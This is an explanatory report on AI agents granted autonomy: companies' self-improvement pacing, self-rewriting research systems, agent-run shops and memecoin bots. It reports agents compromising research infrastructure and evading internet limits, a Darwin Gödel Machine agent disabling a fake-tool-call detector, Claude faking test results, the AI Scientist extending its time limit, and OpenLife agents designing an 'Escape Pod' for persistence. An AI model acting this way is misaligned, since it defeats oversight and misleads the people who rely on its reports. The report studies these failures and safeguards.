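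OpenAI's position is similarly divided. It wants an automated researcher by 2028, but says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely and that its reasons for automating research don't make rapid RSI desirable. Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and also promised to let in independent evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. A company could still use a model it held back to help build the next one.

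A company can automate AI research and still sincerely call for the industry to slow down. It might prefer that everyone slow down, but would rather continue than be the only one to stop. This is Carlsmith's argument about competition, and Anthropic said almost the same thing in June. It expected to slow or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify, and thought that stopping alone would mostly change who was in front.

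A less charitable explanation is that the warnings are good publicity. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that xAI had raised $20 billion. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists a marketing ploy as one of several readings of Amodei's essay but chooses to take his worries at face value. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies from newcomers.

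Anthropic's later delays are better evidence of what the company believes than Amodei's September essay, because a company gives up more by delaying than by publishing an essay.

### When companies took the powers back

OpenAI withdrew some of its agents' freedom on July 20, after discovering that they had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that runs the isolated environments in which its models train, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. Some work resumed under stronger controls, but other work was still paused in early September.

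On August 7, early evidence that a new model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further limits on where OpenAI could run it. Over the following week, the compute allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that total compute fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that researchers find other uses for compute when new controls block one use. A company can therefore restrict its most dangerous model without doing much less AI research, which makes such restrictions easier to adopt but less effective at slowing the field.

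There was another pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. By then, Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

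The companies could revoke all of these grants, and they did. But several of the pauses came only after an agent had taken a power nobody gave it. Stopping training also leaves in place whatever earlier agents contributed to models the company has already trained.

Catching problems earlier depends on monitoring, and at this scale people can do very little of it themselves. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action on the main internal platform before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems, and 50 cases a week is a small sample for determining which.

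In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also delayed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. He said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

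This is stronger evidence than the September essay, because Anthropic acted alone and accepted a disadvantage. It had said in the June report that a pause by one company would accomplish little. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18, the same article reports, so at least one competitor didn't slow its releases.

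Anthropic also adopted what Amodei calls a speed limit. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on future models during the first 14 days after training it. Safety work is exempt. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build another. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do."

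A wait slows research more when a company uses each model for a shorter time. If a model would otherwise help with research for six months before a better one replaced it, a 14-day wait removes about 8% of that time and a 90-day wait about half. Older models can continue the work in the meantime, so the actual loss to research is smaller. A 14-day wait seems to allow time for inspection without seriously slowing research.

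The outside checks may also turn out weaker than the companies promised. In December the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were letting evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also objected that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely but doesn't explain how the company would find out.

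## Research systems built to rewrite themselves

AI companies publish figures on how much research their agents do, but rarely the agents' code. Other researchers have published whole systems, often with code and logs, in which an agent rewrites its own scaffold. Readers can see much more precisely what power the researchers gave these agents.

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a real AI system, because a new tool may help one model and confuse another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes helped instead of requiring proof.

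### How the loop works

Their system starts with one simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer.
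3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. On the harder of two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

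The system prefers parents with high scores and few offspring. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. The researchers want this because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that leads to better agents several generations later.

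The changes were fairly ordinary programming. One agent, from which many later agents descended, gained a tool that replaces a single passage instead of the whole file. Another change made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only the tests.

### What the rewriting gained

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

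Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, so they differ from the full results.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
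| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version, the starting agent makes every change, so it redesigns other agents but never gets better at redesigning. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the self-modifying version. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from searching for a better scaffold, which doesn't require an agent that modifies itself. Somebody who only wants a better coding agent could get much of the benefit while giving the agent less power.

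The remaining 11 points may not all come from self-modification either. The full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the version without self-modification cost around $10,000, so the full system also had more compute. The resulting agent performed about as well as OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51% of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that expert engineers are expensive too, and that the cost of running models will fall.

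Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But with the same model, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 36.8% on that benchmark, against 35.6% for the starting agent. The researchers interpret both results as evidence of general improvements, but the SWE-bench result is much more convincing.

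### What each system may change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can rewrite its tools and working methods but not the step that proposes improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its agent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that can modify both parts. The modifying part starts with little more than an instruction to change any part of the code. During the runs, it added a memory for its conclusions and a tracker for comparing scores across generations.

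One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The best agents were typically right 71% of the time, while a version in which the part that makes modifications never changed typically scored zero. The zero is misleading because the starting agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, and the difference from 71% wasn't statistically significant.

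The best evidence that the system got better at making improvements comes from a transfer test in *Hyperagents*. Modifying parts that had evolved on paper review and robotics were kept from changing further and used to build graders for Olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds the graders reached 63% accuracy, against zero for graders built by the original modifying part. But when systems could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, one that started from scratch reached 61% and one with the transferred parts reached 64%, not a significant difference. The earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the final score. *Hyperagents* states that its results don't show self-accelerating improvement.

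AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve other programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model produces variants of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. This doesn't require AlphaEvolve to rewrite its own scaffold, so it isn't self-modification in the sense used here. The distinction is less clear for some uses listed in *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), such as data-centre scheduling and faster code for matrix multiplication. Language models depend on both, so AlphaEvolve could indirectly make its own successor cheaper to train.

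The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a smaller system, autoresearch, in 2026. According to Garry's List, one of its three main files is fixed, the agent edits another, and the third holds the human's instructions. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks its score, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. It can run about 100 experiments in a night. This resembles the deepest level of self-modification, training a successor, but the small model doesn't replace the agent that runs the experiments.

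| System | What the agent may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, including tools, prompts and workflow | Model weights, benchmark, proposal step, choice of parents, number of rounds, sandbox |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the part that proposes and makes changes | Model weights, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, time per round, sandbox, and choice of parents in the main experiments |
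| AlphaEvolve | The program the user wants improved | The user's problem statement and evaluator |
| autoresearch | The training code of a small model | The human's instructions, one code file, five minutes per experiment |

The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. The fixed parts of the system also limit, in theory, what self-modification can achieve. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive as changeable, and its model calls and test feedback as external resources. If those resources stay the same, a fixed program could in principle simulate the whole process. Rewriting may make the agent much more effective, but it doesn't make new problems computable.

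### Stronger successors

Later papers report much higher scores. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares evidence from several tasks and lines of descent before it makes a change, whereas earlier systems typically used one agent's attempt at one task. It raised a fairly small Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though that model might have done well without it.

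*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SWE-bench results for several of these systems. The Self-Improving Coding Agent rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset. In this system, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far always makes the next change. On a different set of 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, reached 56.7%, and the Mendel system reached 78.3%. Because the systems used different models and tasks, the rising scores across systems don't show that the loops themselves are improving.

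Researchers are also changing when testing happens. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so a change can take effect without a separate round of tests. That makes sense for a temporary tool, but it would be riskier for something that later tasks depend on.

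### Why researchers grant the power

Zhang and colleagues' main reason for building their system is that AI development still depends on people, who limit its pace. They argue that automating it safely would bring its benefits sooner, and that agents could find designs that people would otherwise have to work out by hand. They are also scientifically curious, and call their system an attempt to realise the "long-held dream of creating a Gödel Machine". They hope agents could also use the same method to make themselves safer and easier to understand.

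Karpathy presented autoresearch more casually, as something for people to "play" with over a weekend. But Fortune (2026) reports that he also wants many agents to work in parallel like a research community, and thinks they could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

Publicity probably plays some part too. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that co-developed the system, ends its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* by asking whether readers want to "make the AI that improves AI" and directing them to its careers page. A research company can gain staff and attention from such a project even if nobody uses the resulting agent. The project still seems to largely fit the curiosity motive described earlier, since the researchers planned when it would end, kept records and published the results.

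The researchers made sure they could easily revoke the agents' autonomy. The agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted internet access, and the archive recorded every change for people to review. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't deploy the evolved agents in real software development, and they advise against running such agents without a sandbox. The *Hyperagents* researchers used similar protections and kept the final test tasks from the agents. They warn that future systems may change faster than people can audit them, which would make even complete records less useful.

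### When a narrow power turned out to be wider

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best-documented failure began when Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run of 150 rounds to fix a fault in Claude. When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out what looked like a command and its result, including a report that all tests had passed, without having run any command.

The researchers inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the model wrote those markers in its own text, it was faking a tool call, and a detector lowered the agent's score. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a genuine but partial solution. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector could then no longer recognise fake tool calls, so it reported none.

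The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the detector was visible. But the detector relied on markers written by the agent's own code, which the agent was free to edit, so the agent could disable the measurement. The sandbox couldn't prevent this because the agent made these edits inside it.

The published code doesn't show whether the agent set out to deceive the researchers. A comment beside the change describes it as replacing text markers with a structured format, which a programmer might do just to tidy the code. The loop favours high scores however they were achieved, so an accidental change that defeats the detector can spread as easily as a deliberate one. The researchers caught the change because they could inspect each modification. In a much larger run, they might need another automated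 check, which could have the same weakness.

In the main experiments, the model that proposed improvements could also have cheated by passing answers to the agents, since it had access to SWE-bench's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. The gains with other models also make it less likely.

An earlier episode is better known but probably less significant. In August 2024 Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to do research and write papers by itself. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* quotes the company's account of two problems. In one run, the system edited a script so that the script kept starting itself. In another, its experiments exceeded their time limit, and it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

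Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a less dramatic explanation from Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the case. The system's coding tool showed a model an error and asked for a fix, and removing the time limit is an obvious fix for a timeout. Nobody had tried to prevent the system from editing that code. The system also may not have modified itself, since the file it edited may have been just the experiment script, which it was supposed to edit, and not the software that ran the script.

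Even if Koppel is right, the researchers gave the system more control than they meant to. They wanted it to change an experiment, but a system that can edit a file can also change the limits written in it. Researchers can prevent this by enforcing the limits outside the file, as *Hyperagents* did with the time allowed for each round. The Darwin Gödel Machine case is harder to prevent, because a measurement may depend on the agent's code in a way its designers haven't noticed.

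### Whether the practice has left the laboratory

Researchers clearly gave these systems that autonomy on purpose but, like other trials, this is weak evidence that anyone wants a self-rewriting agent for everyday work. A researcher can publish an interesting failure without facing the consequences a company would face if the agent failed on its payroll system.

The more limited systems have some practical use. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption software for Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve's users delegate the search for solutions but keep much of the judgment about what counts as success. A programmer still supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator, which can take a lot of work. In the mathematical projects described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding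 the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Autoresearch spread quickly. legost.in's *autoresearch* reports that the project had 12,439 forks, or copies on GitHub, by June 10, 2026. Anyone can make a fork in seconds, so this measures interest better than use. Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* reports that Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran it overnight and announced a 19% improvement in a custom model's validation scores. This is one person's account of his own success, but it still shows someone outside the project deliberately giving an agent autonomy, apparently for a practical benefit. He let it edit training code for one night and could discard the edits in the morning.

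Agents that edit their own instructions are easier to find in ordinary use. For example, some coding agents add notes to their own instruction files, and some hobbyists let an agent edit its own personality file. At AI companies, agents help train their successors under human direction. Most of these papers study agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, and that practice is harder to observe from outside. A vendor could provide better evidence of demand for scaffold rewriting by offering it as a setting that is off by default and publishing how many customers turn it on and leave it on.

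## Trials in which agents are given a budget

The self-rewriting agents worked on benchmark tasks and had no money to spend. Other organisers have given agents a budget and told them to run a business, or just to stay in operation, to see what they would do. These trials mainly test the power to acquire resources.

### A vending business in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial as a way to measure whether a model can work for days or weeks without help, which would make it worth more to a business. Andon Labs had already tested this in a simulation called Vending-Bench.

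The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published has a placeholder instead of the starting sum, but a chart in the same report tracks the shop's net value over time. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. It had less freedom than it was led to believe, because its email tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent.

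Claudius lost money. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic thought better tools and prompts would fix many of the mistakes, and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please.

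Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer Claude models. Claudius now had customer records and a web browser, and could see what it had paid for each item. It also had a manager agent, a colleague that made merchandise, and machines in New York and London. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface, so Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

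Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The manager was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Since Anthropic was changing the models, prompts and tools during the same months, nobody can say how much each change contributed. Its account also omits the cost of the model calls, which an agent would have to cover to support itself.

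People also stopped the agents from making mistakes. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance when an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies that had made over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

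The report also describes customers who copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human had to make the final purchase. An agent with its own payment card could have lost thousands of dollars, so the losses in these trials probably understate what the same models would have lost with more freedom.

### A shop with a lease and employees

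In April 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude, had to spend less than that and turn a profit, though SFist (2026) reports that the founders didn't expect the shop to make much money.

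Luna could do much more than Claudius. It chose the merchandise and interviewed job applicants. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, Fortune (2026) reports, and if Luna cancels a shift, people at the company arrange the pay.

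Soon after the opening, Luna said it could make a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely, and they were right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty in September. By then, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of its model calls.

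Even these figures probably understate the cost of running the shop. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would account for nearly all of the $40,000 decline. Luna's sales didn't cover even its model calls, so they can't have paid for the staff, stock and painters. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some of the costs from outside Luna's budget, which would make the $100,000 Luna's spending allowance rather than the full cost of the trial.

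It is also unclear how much Luna manages by itself. In August it fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which the company called the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). But Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and somebody had to remind it (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). One of the remaining workers told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist (quoted by Slashdot). He also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

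Andon Labs runs a similar trial in a Stockholm café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

### Agents watched by the public

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives its agents open-ended goals instead of a business to run. Since 2025, it has run models from several companies in a group chat that anyone can follow online, and each model has its own computer. The first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it. The public audience makes such results hard to interpret, because people may donate only because AI agents are running the campaign.

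### Agents that had to stay alive

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, gave their agents no business or assigned task at all. The researchers work on artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike behaviour in software and machines. They wanted to know whether an agent could keep itself going in the real world, and ran six agents for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. The trial was still continuing when they wrote. (Some people also run agents that must pay for their own servers outside any study.)

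The agents could use websites, send messages, run code and, to some extent, make payments. They started with a fixed balance of $600, though Masumori and colleagues don't make clear whether this was for each agent or shared by all six. Every model call reduced the balance. An agent that ran out of money would stop, which the researchers called death.

A language model remembers nothing between calls, so the agents relied on stored text. A timer started each agent at intervals, and the software loaded files describing who the agent was and how it should act. The agent could modify itself by rewriting these files, which changed its instructions and memory for later sessions. The system could also build missing tools, a limited change to the scaffold, and a seventh agent made further code changes under human oversight. None of the agents trained a successor.

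The interval between wake-ups had a large effect on how long the money lasted. Each wake-up cost "a few cents". Assuming four cents, an agent that wakes every five minutes spends $11.52 a day on waking, so $600 lasts 52 days if it does nothing else. An agent that wakes once an hour spends 96 cents a day, and the same money lasts 625 days. The researchers used five-minute intervals at first, and the first agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

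They changed the agents' conditions several times:

| When | What the researchers changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the trial | Lengthened the wake interval, and later let agents set it themselves | The first agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next session |
| Late April | Removed instructions to act as an assistant, to stay silent when idle and not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power | Self-initiated messages rose steeply |
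| May 9 | Began paying an allowance of $15 a day | Agents sent fewer messages, but a high share were still self-initiated |

The April change is the clearest case in these trials of people deliberately giving an agent autonomy. The researchers built on OpenClaw, open-source agent software that came with a safety clause stating that the agent had no independent goals. They removed that clause and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the transcript labels from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

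The rise in activity is weak evidence that the agents developed a will of their own. The researchers counted a message as self-initiated if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. An agent that wakes on a timer will send more such messages once an instruction to stay silent is removed, whether or not it wishes to survive. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effect of the new framing. They also kept adding tools during the trial, and some agents knew they were part of an artificial-life project.

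The rule that agents must earn or die lasted only about six weeks, until the May change, because none had earned enough to support itself before the starting balance ran out. The researchers blame both the agents, which were poor at finding useful things to do without a task, and the phone checks and other online tests for human users, which block agents from opening accounts.

Sami later compiled 20 of its essays into a book and put it on sale. In mid-June a stranger bought a copy for $5, enough to cover eight hours of a $15 daily allowance. This was the first income any of the agents earned on its own. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and the agents kept websites and posted on X, but people would pay for almost none of this work.

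One agent also accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents together designed an "Escape Pod" procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another host once the other agents agreed that its original host had failed. This is an early step towards persistence that would make an agent hard to stop, though Masumori and colleagues don't report that any agent used the procedure.

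People could still stop all of the agents. They also monitored them, created accounts, repaired failures, made changes that the agents asked for and paid the allowance. In Qu and colleagues' scheme this is still Level 1, because the agents depended on a human sponsor. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt to escape containment, but say this does not guarantee safety because the trial was so contained.

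### Measurement, publicity or a product

Andon Labs says it mainly wants to measure what agents can do. Axel Backlund, a co-founder, told Observer that there is "a lack of measuring A.I." *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's reasons, traces the work to a worry that a misaligned AI could earn money and use it for its own ends. Vending-Bench began as part of a set of tests for dangerous abilities.

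The way Andon Labs monitored its vending agents supports this. Separate AI systems searched the agents' messages for misbehaviour as they worked, and a reasoning model later reviewed the records. The company also asked each agent to reflect on its goals every day. It let the agents write notes they were told were private, and monitored those too. This monitoring takes effort and does little to increase sales or publicity. The company also published results that make its agents look bad, although funny failures attract publicity as well.

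The shop is less well designed for measurement. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the company presented the shop as a controlled experiment, but there is no matching shop with a human manager. The founders also told KTVU that they would switch Luna to better models as these came out. That makes sense if they want the shop to succeed or to find out what the latest model can do, but it makes Luna's results hard to compare from month to month.

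The local reporter Jay Barmann thinks the shop has no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), he concedes that covering the story helps the company. Publicity also distorts what the shop can measure, because some people come to see an AI rather than to buy something. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name from its 13th day, notes that "the novelty brings people in once."

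The evidence of a product motive is better. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses. Pion gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking, and lets them work without constant supervision once a person has set the general direction. *Andon Labs*, the start-up's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". In the August 2025 report, however, the company had promised to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain its systems were robust. Andon Labs says Pion will allow many more experiments than it could run itself, so the product could also serve measurement.

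Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since running a shop successfully would be good advertising for Claude. But it reported that the shop lost money in the first phase, and it described the agents' mistakes at length in the second. OpenLife looks more like a scientific project than a product. Some of its researchers work at companies, but they are cautious about releasing the full code for fear of misuse.

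### Whether anyone would do this without an audience

Like other trials, these are poor evidence that people would do the same with their own money. If Andon Labs loses $40,000 on a shop, it still gets data, press coverage and experience with its platform, while an ordinary shopkeeper would only lose the money.

Pion could eventually provide better evidence, because its users will decide whether to hand over businesses of their own. So far it has a waiting list, which shows interest but not use. According to a Russian news report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), the businesses already running on Pion still lose money, and Andon Labs is offering some teams grants to test it. Those teams would risk less of their own money than paying customers.

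An audience also changes how the agents perform. Anthropic's employees kept trying to trick Claudius, and when they began to lose interest, the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try, who talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. An agent running unnoticed in an ordinary office might face fewer such attacks, but it might also have nobody to point out mistakes such as the illegal onion contract.

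## Agents with their own tokens and wallets

An audience can also pay an agent's costs, most easily by buying a memecoin, a crypto token whose price depends on attention rather than on any product. Since 2024, people have launched thousands of agents with crypto wallets, and many have their own tokens. The creators often say they have set their agents free.

### How posts turn into money

Attention usually becomes money in four steps:

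1. An agent posts on X, and some of the posts spread.
2. Somebody launches a memecoin named after the agent or one of its jokes. This may be the creator, the agent or a stranger.
3. Followers buy the coin. The price rises, which attracts more attention and more buyers.
4. People who got their tokens early, often including the creator, can sell them to later buyers at a profit.

A memecoin earns nothing, so any money a holder takes out comes from other buyers. News reports usually give a coin's market value, which is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens. *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, by Squiffs, reports that a coin called GOAT went from a market value of $4,000 at launch to $19 million soon afterwards. Someone who bought 1% of the tokens for about $40 at launch would then have had $190,000 on paper.

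Turning that into cash is harder, because selling lowers the price. Many tokens trade through a shared pool of tokens and money. In a common design, if the pool holds $x$ tokens and $y$ dollars, a person who sells $d$ tokens receives

$$\frac{y \times d}{x + d}$$

Suppose a pool holds 50 million tokens and $500,000, so that one token costs a cent. If a billion tokens exist, the coin's market value is $10 million. A creator who owns 5% of them has $500,000 on paper, but she gets only $250,000 if she sells them all at once, and the price falls to a quarter of a cent. Everyone else's tokens have then lost three-quarters of their value. (These numbers are invented.)

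People can launch a coin tied to an agent without the consent of the agent's creator. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, announced that he would never launch a coin or accept fees from one. Speculators launched one anyway, and Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reports that it lost 96% of its value in 24 hours. So the existence of a coin is not, by itself, evidence that the agent's creator wanted money.

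### Why apparent independence raises the price

Millions of memecoins compete for the same buyers, so a coin needs a story. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* suggests that GOAT sold well partly because AI systems seemed to have spent months coming up with the idea behind it. Most memecoins depend on insiders and influencers to promote them, so a coin that seems to come from a machine's strange obsession looks less like somebody's scheme.

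The best evidence that buyers cared whether Truth Terminal wrote its own posts is a drop in the price of GOAT, the coin the bot had inspired. Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that the price plummeted when somebody noticed a spelling error in the posts and concluded that a human was writing them. Language models make spelling errors too, so the error didn't prove this, and the price later recovered.

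Buyers seem to have cared much less about whether a human supervised the bot. Blockworks reported that the bot's creator approved its posts, and doubted that the average buyer would mind. So buyers may have been attracted by the belief that an AI wrote the posts, without asking for much proof that it acted independently.

This gives creators a reason to exaggerate. Handing over control is risky, because the agent may post something that gets its account banned, or a stranger may trick it into emptying its wallet. Letting people believe that the agent is in control avoids most of that risk and can raise the token's price just as much. The most profitable arrangement is probably an agent that looks independent but is controlled by a careful person. An announcement that an agent is free proves nothing, though builders who seal its keys in hardware to gain investors' trust can at least offer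 a proof.

### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Helm, a reporter at The Information, describes Ayrey's AI experiments as a quirky passion project until investors noticed them. In March 2024 Ayrey set up the website Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. In one conversation they invented a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a joke research paper about the religion with Claude as co-author.

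He then trained Meta's open model Llama 70B on his own conversations with Claude, to create an imitation of himself that could keep talking to Claude while he did something else. According to Pirate Wires, a technology publication that covers him sympathetically, a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests, and the result was much cruder and more attention-seeking than he intended. He named it Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X in June 2024.

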